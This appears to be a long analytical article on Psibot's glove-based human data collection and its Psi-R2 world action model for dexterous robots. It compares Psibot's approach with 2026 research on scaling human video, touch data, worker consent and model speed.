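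Across three tasks, policies trained on the commands succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 11% for policies trained on the positions alone. Psibot's touch sensors may recover some of the missing information, since they register when the hand is pressing on something, but Psibot has not published a comparable test. DexPort weighs nearly a kilogram, which limits how long anyone can use it.

SEED-UMI records human hands using matching exoskeletons for the person and the robot. The same kind of sensor measures both hands, and the wrist camera films the same outer frame during recording and when the robot works. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for those trained on teleoperation. The exoskeleton fits only one model of robot hand, so a different model needs a new exoskeleton.

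*DexEXO* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exoskeleton designed mainly for comfort, which moves a dummy copy of a robot hand. The researchers calculate that it fits hands from 140 to 217 mm long without individual calibration, which would help a company that shares equipment among hundreds of workers. In a trial with 14 students, 79% of attempts to cut a strip of tape with scissors succeeded with this exoskeleton, and none succeeded with camera-based teleoperation or DexUMI, an earlier exoskeleton. DexUMI was faster for stacking cups.

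| Device | Finger joints recorded | Records touch? | Speed compared with teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexPort (Xie and colleagues) | 20 | No | 122 recordings in 30 minutes, against 86 |
| SEED-UMI (Yu and colleagues) | 20 | No | 52 recordings in 30 minutes, against 18 |
| DexEXO (Zhu and colleagues) | 6 | No | 12 seconds to stack three cups, against 69 |

All three devices are closely matched to a particular robot hand, and all three beat teleoperation. The last column can't be used to rank them against each other because the tasks were different. Psibot's glove instead records the human hand itself. This leaves a larger embodiment gap to close later, but the recordings should stay more useful if Psibot redesigns its robot hand, which makes the glove a sensible choice for a company trying to build an archive.

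### The million-hour target

By the end of 2025, Psibot had collected tens of thousands of hours of recordings in a dataset called Psi-SynNet-v0. The 95,472 hours it reported in March 2026 cover 4,821 tasks, 1,382 kinds of object and 294 settings. That averages about 20 hours per task. The total combines glove and bare-hand recordings, and Psibot has not published the split, so outsiders can't tell how many hours have the accuracy it claims for the glove.

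In April the company released 1,000 hours of glove recordings for anyone to use. Gasgoo called this the industry's largest open collection of its kind and put Psibot's total at 100,000 hours, which matches the combined human and robot hours in the March post. The claim to be the largest is doubtful because Pei lists World In Your Hands, a December 2025 dataset that also has more than 1,000 hours and includes touch data.

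In July the founder repeated the target of a million hours by the end of 2026, according to Al Bayan's *«بسي بوت» الصينية للذكاء الاصطناعي تقترب من تقييم 1.48 مليار دولار* (2026). Psibot does not appear to have published a new total since April. To reach the target from its March figure, it would have to add about 100,000 hours a month, more than it had collected in total by then. That would take roughly 570 people recording eight hours a day, 22 days a month, if every hour were usable. If 15% of the recordings failed the quality checks, as in one large project that Pei describes, it would take about 670 people.

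Money should not be the main obstacle to recording the remaining 905,000 hours. At Pei's estimate of 100 to 200 yuan an hour for first-person video, they would cost between 90m and 180m yuan, less than a tenth of what Psibot said it raised in March. Glove recordings could cost more or less than video. Finding enough workplaces that will allow the gloves and cameras may be harder.

Reaching the target might not set Psibot apart, either. Huang Darong, who runs a data start-up, says in DoNews's *机器人的数据生意：真需求，还是自循环？* (2026) that two other Chinese companies, Jianzhi (简智) and Guanglun (光轮), can record a million hours a month. Huang adds that few companies in China buy first-person video in bulk, because they can't afford it. A million hours of glove recordings with touch would be rare, but if most of those hours were ordinary video, competitors could match them within months.

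### The people in the recordings

Psibot's technical post explains how the company processes recordings of workers, but not how it pays them or obtains their consent. Information about such work in China comes from elsewhere in the industry. TMTPost's *我每天做8小时家务，给机器人当燃料* (2026) is a first-hand account by Peng Jieke, who recorded housework for robot training. Peng and the other recorders tidied desks, cleaned, made beds and folded clothes while cameras and sensors captured the order of their movements, where they gripped each object and how hard. Peng describes the job as selling body data by the second. A colleague waiting in line said that robots would soon do all the work and that the two of them would have to look for new jobs.

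Pei says crowdsourced first-person video pays between $1 and $15 an hour, depending on the region, but gives no separate figure for China. Companies typically pay only for the hours they accept. At $5 an accepted hour, someone who has 15% of their recordings rejected earns $4.25 for each hour they record, and so bears part of the cost of quality control.

Consent is complicated when an employer brings in the gloves, because workers may not feel free to refuse. Bystanders are also a problem, because a first-person camera will film customers, guests and relatives in the supermarkets, hotels and homes where Psibot says its system can record. Psibot says it trains on unaltered images, by which it mainly means that it doesn't disguise human hands as robot hands. It may still blur faces earlier, but its technical post doesn't mention doing so.

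Pei recommends that every recording include a pseudonym for the worker, the location, a record of consent and a note of whether identifying details have been removed. China's first quality standard for embodied AI datasets took effect on 1 November 2026. Its eight criteria include completeness, diversity and security, but not consent or pay. Recordings can also be sold, so someone who agrees to record for one company could end up training another company's robots. In January 2026, a provincial data exchange handled its first sale of an embodied AI dataset, which included video and joint angles.

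## How much human recordings improve a robot

Psibot plans to record a million hours of human activity, on the assumption that robots get better at handling objects when they are trained on more of these recordings. Zheng, Niu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA and two American universities tested that assumption in *EgoScale* (February 2026). They trained the same vision-language-action model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then compared how well each version controlled a robot.

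### What 20,000 hours did for one robot

The full collection contained 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops, workshops and factories. It covered 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects. For most of the video, software estimated hand positions from the images, which introduced a lot of noise. The researchers also used 829 hours from Apple headsets, which track hands more accurately.

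The robot had two arms and a pair of hands with 22 degrees of freedom each. Its five tasks were hard by the standards of the field:

- rolling up a T-shirt and putting it in a basket
- separating one card from a deck and slotting it into a holder
- picking up tongs and moving fruit with them
- unscrewing a bottle cap
- drawing liquid into a syringe and injecting it into another tube

After pre-training on human video, each version of the model trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task (20 for the T-shirt). The researchers scored attempts from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as picking up the syringe, which earned 0.1. The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours.

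They also measured each model's *validation loss*. They gave the model 2,000 recordings that it had not trained on, had it predict the person's next wrist and finger movements, and averaged the squared errors. The models with the least data soon began to memorise their recordings, and their loss stopped falling or rose. Across the five sizes, the best loss *L* followed the amount of data *D* almost perfectly:

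*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(*D*)

The loss falls with the logarithm of the amount of data, so every tenfold increase lowers it by the same amount, 0.003 × ln(10), or about 0.007. Going from 100,000 to a million hours lowers the loss only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but it takes 900,000 new hours instead of 9,000.

The formula makes sense if *D* is in thousands of hours. The loss then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and would be about 0.003 at a million. The paper gives *D* in hours, but that can't be right, because the loss at 20,000 hours would be about −0.006, and an average of squared errors can't be negative.

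Even with that correction, the line reaches zero at about 3 million hours. It must flatten before then, possibly well before a million hours, because two people unscrewing the same cap move differently and no model could predict their movements perfectly. The robot's scores would reach a perfect 1.0 even sooner, at around 170,000 hours, if they kept rising at the same rate per tenfold increase in hours. Zheng and colleagues saw no flattening up to 20,000 hours and declined to extrapolate. Their five points show that human video helped a great deal over a twentyfold range, but Psibot's March archive was already almost five times the top of that range, and its target is fifty times the top.

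### A result at a million hours

In August, the Californian company Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, a world action model it had trained on more than a million hours of first-person human video. The company said that robot performance kept improving.

The newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the scores behind this claim. After further training on robot data, the model scored 20% on 14 tasks with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Going from 100,000 hours to a million, which is close to the increase Psibot is planning, added eight points. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 added 17 points with a tenth as many new hours.

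One task may account for most of the average gain. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with 100,000 hours or fewer, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. If that task is one of the 14 and they all count equally, it accounts for more than six of the eight points, which would leave very little improvement on the rest. But a customer who needs keys turned would care only about that task. These are a company's figures for its own model. They suggest that Psibot could reach its target and see only a modest average gain, with a few tasks going from impossible to reliable, though nobody can yet predict which ones.

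Psibot's archive is also becoming less unusual. In November NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of human recordings from its internal collection of a million hours (O'Shei, 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). The recordings combine first-person video with continuous tracking of the head and hands. Any developer can now download roughly as many hours as Psibot used in March, so Psibot's recordings give it an advantage only if they are better per hour than NVIDIA's.

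### Arms improve more than fingers

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. With the full amount, the models' errors in predicting the position of a real robot's wrists fell by about a fifth. Their errors in predicting wrist rotation and fingertip positions did not fall consistently.

Success in simulated kitchen tasks rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for a vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for a world action model. Each figure comes from 240 attempts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

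The finding about fingers is awkward for Psibot, which specialises in dexterity. Yuan and colleagues suspect that errors in estimating hand positions from video obscure small finger movements, and that human and robot fingers need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. A glove could help with the first problem but not the second. Their largest dataset was also near the bottom of the size range that Zheng and colleagues tested, so finger movements may need more data.

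### Better recordings or more of them?

The strongest evidence for gloves comes from Liber-0, a robot model whose developers recorded people with a thin 131-gram glove and cameras on the head and wrists. Pei reports that 10,000 hours of these recordings produced a better robot than 2 million hours of web video of people, after identical post-training. The developers published the result in a blog post without releasing their code. Some of the improvement may come from the wrist cameras rather than the glove.

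*LaST-HD* (2026) compares the methods more directly in a smaller experiment. Researchers trained the same model on either 60 glove demonstrations or 60 demonstrations with bare hands and a camera. The robot succeeded 73% of the time with the glove data and 63% with the bare-hand data. The glove data also led to better results than 12 demonstrations on the robot itself, which took as long to collect.

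Psibot says that noisy human data can make a model worse, but other results suggest that it may be discarding useful data. *LDA-1B* (2026) reports a 10% gain from including low-quality trajectories that developers usually discard. In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a world action model only to predict what the camera would see next, using 15,000 hours of human video without hand positions. Its success rate on a simulated benchmark rose from 3.2% to 9.5%. Training on 12,000 hours with hand positions, but without the video-only stage, gave 6.4%, and combining the two gave 10.8%.

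A recording with poor hand tracking can therefore still teach a model how cloth folds or how a cup tips. This matters for Psibot because its models predict video. But Sun and colleagues used robots with two-finger grippers, and accurate finger positions would help a five-fingered hand more.

### Psibot's rankings

In *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery*, Psibot ranks the kinds of variety that a collection of human recordings needs:

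variety of tasks > variety of objects >> variety of scenes

It also ranks the things worth measuring:

accurate 3D hand position >> touch > 2D image features

The double sign means "far more important than". The second ranking is from the Chinese text, while the English version also has a double sign between touch and 2D features. 2D features include object outlines and marked points on a hand, which developers often extract from video to help a model.

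Psibot says it based these rankings on months of experiments, but it publishes no tables of the results, so outsiders can't tell how large the differences were or how many robots and attempts were involved. Its reasons for the rankings are still specific enough to compare with other people's results.

**Scenes.** Psibot puts scenes last because its models start from a video generator that has already learned what many places look like. It reports that policies built on the generator coped with unfamiliar backgrounds, while those built without it often failed. Psibot may be too optimistic. Sun and colleagues trained a robot to put objects in a basket, and it succeeded 60% of the time in familiar conditions but never in a new scene. Adding human demonstrations from the new scene raised its success rate only to 20%, whereas with new objects, human demonstrations raised it from 10% to 60%. DexWild,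 a 2025 project that recorded gloved hands in 93 environments, also found that more varied environments helped, according to Pei. Psibot's recordings cover 294 settings, but its robots could still struggle in a new warehouse.

**Objects and tasks.** Psibot treats every job as an object plus a way of handling it, so a model needs to see many of both. It puts tasks first because it found that handling new kinds of task was the hardest ability for its models to learn, and that models trained on more kinds of task did better at this.

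Sun and colleagues tested the quantity and variety of recordings separately. In one test, they took the 500 most common tasks in their data and increased the recordings of them from 1,000 to 4,000 hours. In the other, they went from 500 tasks to 6,000 at about two hours per task, for a total of 12,000 hours. Scores for long sequences rose from 12.0 to 16.2 in both tests. Scores for coping with unfamiliar conditions rose from 5.0 to 7.8 with more hours on the same tasks, and to 7.0 with more tasks. The 500-task collection therefore did as well or better with a third of the hours. Precision also got worse as they added rarer tasks.

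This is a real objection to collecting as many tasks as possible, especially for a company that wants to assemble phones. Psibot averages about 20 hours per task, ten times the average in the 6,000-task collection, so it may have enough recordings of each task to avoid the problem. But if packing boxes takes up thousands of hours, many other tasks will have very few.

Neither ranking includes the variety of people. Pei reports that in the Liber-0 experiments, raising the number of people who made a fixed set of glove recordings from one to 100 increased the robot's score from 12.7 to 40.1. Psibot publishes counts of tasks, objects and settings, but not of the people who wore the gloves. Its plan to put gloves on ordinary workers should bring in many different people.

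Psibot calls accurate 3D hand position the bridge from a model that makes flat video to one that can act in space. Zheng and colleagues also found that finger data mattered. When they kept only the wrist data from their human recordings, the resulting policies gripped tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. Predicting fingertip positions worked better, but small errors could produce impossible finger poses. Converting the recordings into joint angles for the robot hand, as Psibot does, gave the most consistent results.

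### Touch as training data

Psibot hides the touch channel whenever it trains on robot data, because most robots have no touch sensors and touch readings from robots and gloves are incompatible. With glove recordings, the model predicts touch along with the next movement instead of receiving touch as an input.

Suppose a worker is pressing a cover onto a phone. The model receives the image and the instruction, then predicts how the fingers will move and what they will feel. Training compares both predictions with the recording. Leaving aside the error in the predicted video, the sum that training tries to reduce is roughly

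error = movement error + *m* × touch error

where *m* is zero for robot data and positive for glove recordings. To predict the touch readings correctly, the model has to work out from the picture when the fingers will meet the cover. It can then use what it has learned on a robot that has no touch sensors.

The drawback is that the robot still can't feel anything. If the cover is a millimetre higher than it looks, the fingers will make contact early and the model will get no signal from them. The model can detect the problem only through the camera, whose view the fingers may be blocking.

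Psibot says that adding touch data clearly improved its world model, and that the model learned to predict contact. The company gives no figures, and a better world model doesn't necessarily mean that a robot drops fewer things.

Cao, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, provide the most useful comparison. They recorded about 2,000 hours of people working in gloves that measure force, and mixed in 100 hours of robot data. Then they tested a two-armed robot on ten delicate tasks, including tying shoelaces and using a laboratory pipette. Seven of the tasks ended in plain success or failure, and these are the average success rates for three kinds of pre-training:

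| Pre-training data | Average success on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| Robot data only | 7% |
| Robot data and human recordings without force | 13% |
| Robot data and human recordings with force | 41% |

Including force in the human recordings made the clearest difference in opening a test tube, which the robot did in eight of ten attempts with the force data and in none without it. Force made no difference in picking up a second object without dropping the first.

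These results are hard to reconcile with Psibot's view that hand position matters far more than touch. The recordings without force still contained hand positions, yet adding them to the robot data improved the result by only six points. Each model attempted each task only ten times, and Cao and colleagues had designed their model around force, so removing it may have hurt performance more than it would in a model designed without it. Still, the experiment gives Psibot good reason to value its touch sensors more than its ranking implies.

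The same study supports Psibot's decision to place touch above 2D features. Average success fell from 41% to 36% when the researchers stopped the model predicting how marked points on the hands would move across the image, and to 14% when they stopped it predicting future force.

The design is closest to Psibot's in predicting force, but Cao and colleagues also gave the model live readings from sensors in the robot's fingertips, which Psibot's method does not use. Pei describes another system, RealDexUMI, in which a person wears the robot's own hand to make the recordings. Its average success rate over eight tasks was 88.75%, and 70% without touch. In a third project, TouchScale, an extra training stage on 500 hours of tactile glove recordings raised the success rate on four contact tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. These results make it likely that touch helps, but none of them test Psibot's method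 of learning from touch in training and then working without it.

Recording touch may also reduce the number of hours needed to improve a robot. In the FACT experiments, validation loss fell from 0.047 to 0.036 as the human recordings grew from 100 to 2,000 hours without force data. With force data, it fell from 0.042 to 0.031. At that rate, adding force data lowered the loss about as much as recording four times as many hours. If the same held at Psibot's scale, 250,000 hours with touch would be about as useful as a million without. Psibot's total mixes glove recordings with bare-hand video, so investors may learn more from the number of hours with touch than from the total.

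These curves also reduce a concern about Psibot's choice of video generator. Yuan and colleagues found that extra human data helped little when they replaced a large generator with a smaller one from the family that Psi-R2 uses. Cao and colleagues started from the same small generator, and their model's loss kept falling as they added human data.

### How much robot data is still needed?

DexWild appears to contradict the approach of Psibot, which used nearly eighteen hours of human recordings for each hour of robot data. DexWild trained a policy on robot and human demonstrations together. With two human demonstrations for every robot one, the policy succeeded 68.5% of the time in unfamiliar places, about four times as often as with robot data alone. With five for every robot one, it did worse, according to Pei.

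The two ratios apply to different stages of training. DexWild's is the mixture that produced the finished policy, so too many human examples could pull the robot towards movements that suit a human hand. Psibot's is for pre-training, and post-training on robot data can then correct some of those habits. Other researchers have used similarly lopsided mixtures early in training:

| Work | Stage | Robot data : human data |
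|---|---|---|
| DexWild | Joint training | 1:2 worked better than 1:5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Pre-training | Human data only |
| Zheng and colleagues | Middle stage | About 1:12 (4 hours to 50) |
| Cao and colleagues | Pre-training | 1:20 |
| Cao and colleagues | Final training | 1:9 worked nearly as well as 1:1 |
| Psibot | Pre-training | About 1:18 |

The last result from Cao and colleagues shows that the ratio of human to robot data has no fixed limit of five to one, even in final training. After their model had learned from about 2,000 hours of human recordings and 100 hours of robot data, 90 human demonstrations and ten robot ones were enough for it to learn a new task.

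The ratio of human to robot data used in training can also differ from the ratio of hours collected. Yuan and colleagues had about five hours of human recordings for every hour of robot data, but trained on only three human examples for every robot example. Psibot says the mixture and order of training matter more than the model's design, but it has published neither the mixture nor the order. The ratio it trains on could be well below eighteen to one.

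How much a model learns from human data may also depend on its robot data. Physical Intelligence found that its models became able to learn from human recordings as the robot data in their pre-training grew more varied, according to Pei. If that applies to Psibot, adding 900,000 human hours to the same 5,417 robot hours could be a poor use of money. Psibot wants to train one particular robot well, not build a model for every robot, so it may need less variety than Physical Intelligence did, but its robot data would still need to cover a good range of tasks and objects.

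A small amount of robot data can be enough when it closely matches the human data. Zheng and colleagues added a middle training stage that used recordings of people and a robot doing similar tasks at similar tables, filmed from the same angles. After that stage, one robot demonstration and 100 human ones were enough for the robot to fold a shirt with 88% success. Without either the large human dataset or the middle stage, it failed. Sun and colleagues' robot folded cloth well with 100 robot demonstrations and 500 human ones, but 20 robot demonstrations were too few unless they first trained the model on thousands of hours of other human tasks.

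In Machine Heart's *How PsiBot Uses 100,000 Hours of Human Data to Power Embodied Intelligence*, Psibot co-founder Chen Yuanpei says that 100,000 hours of human data can largely replace data from real robots. Psibot's own technical post reports more limited results. The company tried replacing the robot data in post-training with human recordings converted for the robot. This worked well for picking up objects and grasping bags, but success rates remained low for assembling smartphones and inserting parts of boxes. Psibot says fewer than 100 real robot trajectories are enough for some jobs, including phone assembly, so those trajectories must supply something that its 95,000 hours of human recordings do not.

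## Psi-R2, the model that moves the robot

Psi-R2 is the world action model (WAM) that Psibot uses to control its robots. Given camera images and an instruction such as "put the cover on the phone", it predicts a short video of the job and the matching joint movements. In *From Human Skill to Robotic Mastery*, Psibot notes that it is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), because it takes in images and words and outputs movements. Researchers who compare the two kinds usually keep the name VLA for policies that were developed from image-and-text models and output only movements.

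### Why Psibot started from a video generator

Psi-R2 began as Wan2.2, a video generator that Alibaba released for anyone to use. Psibot trained a version with 5bn parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) further on its own recordings. Wan2.2 had already learned a good deal from ordinary video about how hands close, cloth folds and cups tip over.

Most VLAs start instead from a model that learned from still pictures and text. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a model lacks. A VLA can carry a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it learned from the web what she looks like and from robot data how to carry things. But it can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data included that skill, because captioned pictures teach it what a shoelace is but not how one comes undone.

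Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* that starting from video makes the rest of training easier. A model that can already predict how a scene will change mainly has to learn which movements cause the change. Robot data is scarce, so it makes sense to save it for what the model can't learn from video.

### How noise becomes video

A generator like Wan2.2 works on a compressed version of a video, which is a much smaller set of numbers. During training, it receives these numbers mixed with random noise and has to separate the two. If *y* is the compressed video, ε is the noise and *t* is the share of noise, the mixture is

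*y*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) · *y* + *t* · ε

At *t* = 0 the video is clean, and at *t* = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the mixture of video and noise, the value of *t*, the current image and the instruction. It predicts ε − *y*, the direction from the video to the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Researchers call this method *flow matching*.

To make a new video, the model starts with pure noise, predicts the direction ε − *y* and takes a small step the opposite way. It then repeats this from the new position. Suppose one of the numbers starts at −0.4 in the noise and should be 0.8. The difference ε − *y* is −1.2, so ten equal steps add 0.12 each and end at 0.8.

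The model needs several steps because the noise could turn into many different futures. For example, a hand might reach for an apple from the left or from the right. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) point out in *iWAM* that the best prediction in a single step is the average of the possible futures, which here would be a blurred hand in the middle. Over several steps, the model settles on one side. But each step requires running the whole network again, which is the main reason world action models are slow.

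A robot's movements are also lists of numbers, so the same method can generate them. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, started from the same size of Wan2.2 as Psibot and trained their model to reduce

error = movement error + λ × video error

where λ sets how much the video counts. Psibot says it trained Psi-R2 to predict future frames and movements together, so its objective probably looks similar, with a touch error added for glove recordings. It has not published the formula or the weights.

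### Predicting frames and movements together

In mathematical terms, Psi-R2 represents the joint distribution

p(frames, actions | current image, instruction)

This is the probability of a particular video and a particular set of movements occurring together, given what the camera shows and what someone has asked for. It equals the product of two simpler probabilities:

p(frames | current image, instruction) × p(actions | frames, current image, instruction)

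In the apple example, the first describes what a successful grasp will look like. The second describes which joint movements would produce those pictures, which roboticists call the *inverse dynamics* problem. An ordinary VLA represents only p(actions | current image, instruction), so it has to go directly from the current image and the instruction to the movements.

The formula suggests why human recordings suit this kind of model. An apple leaves the table in much the same way whether a person or a robot lifts it, so human video can teach much of the first part, while the second part depends on the robot's own joints. Ye and colleagues found some support for this with DreamZero, their 14bn-parameter world action model. When they added 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or of a different robot, without any record of the movements, DreamZero's performance on tasks missing from its robot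 data improved by more than 42% in relative terms.

The formula holds for any model of frames and actions, so it doesn't show how Psi-R2 computes them. Some world action models finish the video before working out the movements from it. DreamZero removes the noise from both at once. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs and favoured this joint approach, with the movements able to draw on the emerging video.

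Psi-R2 may work the same way, but Psibot doesn't say whether the model uses the video to generate movements. Its post also leaves out how far ahead the model predicts, how many movements it generates at a time and how many steps it takes to remove the noise.

### The training mix and the final hundred examples

All 5,417 hours of robot data in Psi-R2's pre-training came from Psibot's own Psi-MobiDex dataset. With the 95,472 hours of human recordings, the total is about sixteen times the 6,400 hours of human and robot data that Wang, Huang and colleagues used for their main model.

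Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on roughly 500 hours of data for its main tests, and Psi-R2's robot data alone is more than ten times that. Psi-R2 might therefore have been capable without any human recordings. To show how much those recordings contribute, Psibot would need to publish results for a version trained only on the robot data.

Psibot says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 robot trajectories is enough for phone assembly, industrial packaging and folding cardboard boxes. If each lasted two minutes, 100 trajectories would total just over three hours of demonstrations. Ye and colleagues used between 12 and 40 hours for each of three household tasks, and Yuan and colleagues used 60 hours to teach a robot to fold towels. But small sets are not unusual. Zhang and colleagues list 50 trajectories for the task-specific training of LingBot-VA, another world action model.

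Psibot's post includes videos of its robots at work but doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts. This is the most important gap in the evidence for Psi-R2. Fine-tuning a model on 100 trajectories doesn't show that it works reliably, and a video shows only that the robot finished the job once. Reliability matters especially in long jobs, because each step adds a chance of failure. If assembling a phone takes five steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time, it will assemble only about 77% of the phones without a mistake.

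### "Raw data in, raw data out"

Psibot changes its human recordings very little before training on them. It retargets the joint positions so that the human and robot data have the same format, and leaves the images unchanged. A recording of a worker therefore pairs pictures of a human hand with movements for a robot hand.

The company tried more elaborate methods first. It edited the images, trained the model to track marked points, and pushed the model's internal representations of human and robot data closer together. Psibot says that making the two kinds of data more alike helped with simple tasks, such as picking things up and putting them down, but worsened performance on long and precise ones.

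Its explanation is that people and robots move differently, and that hiding the difference makes the model confuse their movements. Suppose a person and a robot both press a cover onto a phone. The person's soft fingertip gives a little and the robot's hard one doesn't, so the correct movements differ slightly. The model can learn a separate movement for each hand if the images show which one is doing the work. But if software has disguised the human hand as a robot hand, two different movements go with the same picture, and the model may use the human one on the robot. That mistake hardly matters when the robot is picking up a bag, but it could ruin a phone assembly.

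Psibot also cites the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with enough computing power eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. The company found that its simple approach had little advantage on small datasets and did best only once it had enough data. It doesn't say how much data that took, and it publishes no results from above or below that amount.

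Other researchers have had good results from deliberately matching human and robot data. Yu and colleagues used matching exoskeletons. Zheng and colleagues used similar tables and camera angles, and their robot then needed only one robot demonstration, alongside the human ones, to learn to fold a shirt.

Matching is meant to save data, because the model has less to learn about how a human hand corresponds to a robot hand. These experiments also avoid Psibot's main objection, because they don't edit pictures to hide a physical difference between two hands. They match the equipment or the camera angle, which makes the recordings themselves more alike. Both projects used far less matched data than Psibot has human recordings, so they don't disprove its claim about large datasets. But they suggest that matched recordings could help in fine-tuning, where Psibot has fewer than 100 robot examples.

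Calling Psibot's data "raw" is also generous. Software estimates hand positions, corrects drift and fills gaps before converting the joints, and that conversion already partly matches the human to the robot. Psibot later uses Psi-W0, its action-conditioned world model, to adapt human movements to the robot. Its position is narrower than the slogan suggests, namely that pre-training data should not disguise whether a hand is human or robotic.

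### From 2.2 seconds to a tenth of a second

Psi-R2 originally took 2.2 seconds to compute its next movements. Psibot says it has cut this to under 100 milliseconds, mainly with three techniques that Ye and colleagues also used on DreamZero:

- *Caching* reuses an earlier prediction when the direction from video to noise has barely changed since the last step. It cut DreamZero's sixteen full steps to about four.
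- *Compiling* combines many small operations into fewer large ones.
- *Quantisation* stores the model's numbers less precisely, which makes the arithmetic faster.

A policy like this generates a *chunk* of movements at a time, and the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. DreamZero's chunks contain 48 movements at 30 a second, so each lasts 1.6 seconds. If Psi-R2's chunks were the same length and each took 2.2 seconds to compute, the robot would stand still for 0.6 seconds between chunks. If each took 100 milliseconds, the next chunk would be ready long before the robot needed it.

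A slower model also leaves the robot acting on older information, because the model works from an image taken before the computation began. An apple rolling at 20 cm a second moves 44 cm in 2.2 seconds, but only 2 cm in 100 milliseconds.

Ten predictions a second is still slow for some purposes. Traditional robot controllers update around 50 times a second, according to The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, and Ye and colleagues say a robot has to react to sudden changes within tens of milliseconds. Psi-R2 could probably follow a slowly rolling apple, but not tighten its grip in time to stop one from slipping.

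A speed-up of at least 22 times is plausible. Ye and colleagues made DreamZero, a model almost three times as large, 38 times faster, from 5.7 seconds to 150 milliseconds. The three techniques above and other engineering made it about 17 times faster. The rest of the speed-up came from extra training that taught the model to produce good movements in a single step, while the video was still mostly noise.

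Psi-R2's speed is harder to compare with its competitors', because Psibot doesn't name the computer it used. Zhang and colleagues timed several models on the same device. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, took 63 milliseconds per chunk, and the world action models took between 300 milliseconds and 5.2 seconds. But hardware makes a large difference. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds on its developers' graphics card and 266 on the one used in *PINT* (Guo, Jing and colleagues, 2026).

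Caching and quantisation are also approximations, so they can make movements less accurate. Psibot would need to publish success rates for the slow and fast versions to show that the speedup caused no important loss in performance.

### Does predicting video help a robot?

Psi-R2's design is based on the assumption that a policy works better if it also learns to predict video. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and disagreed about when it helps. The four main studies did not include Psi-R2, so they are evidence about its design rather than its performance.

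The most favourable results come from Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA. They trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied work by a two-armed robot, then tested it in new surroundings with new objects. They also used the same data to train versions of two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, that had already learned from thousands of hours of other robot data. Each model made 80 attempts at ten tasks from the training data and 80 at ten new ones, with partial credit for unfinished work.

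DreamZero scored 62.2% on the tasks from its training data, against 27.4% for the best VLA. On new tasks such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it scored 39.5% against 16.3%. Full success was much rarer. In a separate test with a single-armed robot, DreamZero completed nine of 40 attempts at new tasks, compared with five for GR00T and three for π0.5.

Two other findings are less encouraging for Psibot. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the video, which the robot carried out. Larger video generators made better predictions and led to better movements, and Psibot's is about a third the size of DreamZero's. DreamZero's lead over the VLAs also shrank after fine-tuning for particular jobs, which is how Psibot prepares its robots. It was clearly better at packing fruit, but about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables.

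Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Huawei, got a more mixed result. They tested existing models in simulation while changing the lighting, the camera angle, the wording of instructions and other conditions. On two-armed tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 74.2% of the time and π0.5 58.6%. On single-armed tasks, π0.5 came first with 85.7%, and the best world action model, Cosmos-Policy, reached 82.2%.

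The world action models coped well with visual noise, clutter and changes in lighting, but did much worse when the camera moved. LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 92.1% to 28.9%, while π0.5's fell from 78.4% to 45.6%. This matters for Psibot because a robot on wheels won't stop in exactly the same place each time.

The study compared models with very different training, so it can't isolate the effect of predicting video. π0.5 was trained on a wide range of robot and web data, whereas Cosmos-Policy was a video generator fine-tuned directly on 185 task demonstrations. Even the ranking is uncertain, because *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse order on the same single-armed benchmark, with 79.7% for Cosmos-Policy and 77.4% for π0.5.

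Yuan and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the robot maker Galaxea AI, ran a more controlled experiment. They built four versions of one model to separate two possible benefits: learning to predict video during training, and generating video while the robot works. These are the success rates on two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin and LIBERO:

| Version | Learns from video prediction | Generates video while working | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
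|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and movements together | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then movements | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video prediction while the robot worked made almost no difference to success and cut computing time to 190 milliseconds, from 810 for the video-first version. Leaving video out of the training lowered success by eight points on one benchmark and four on the other. When a real robot folded towels, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. The researchers concluded that the main benefit comes from learning to predict video, and that the robot may not need the predictions. A VLA, the version of π0.5 with prior robot training, still did best on the towels.

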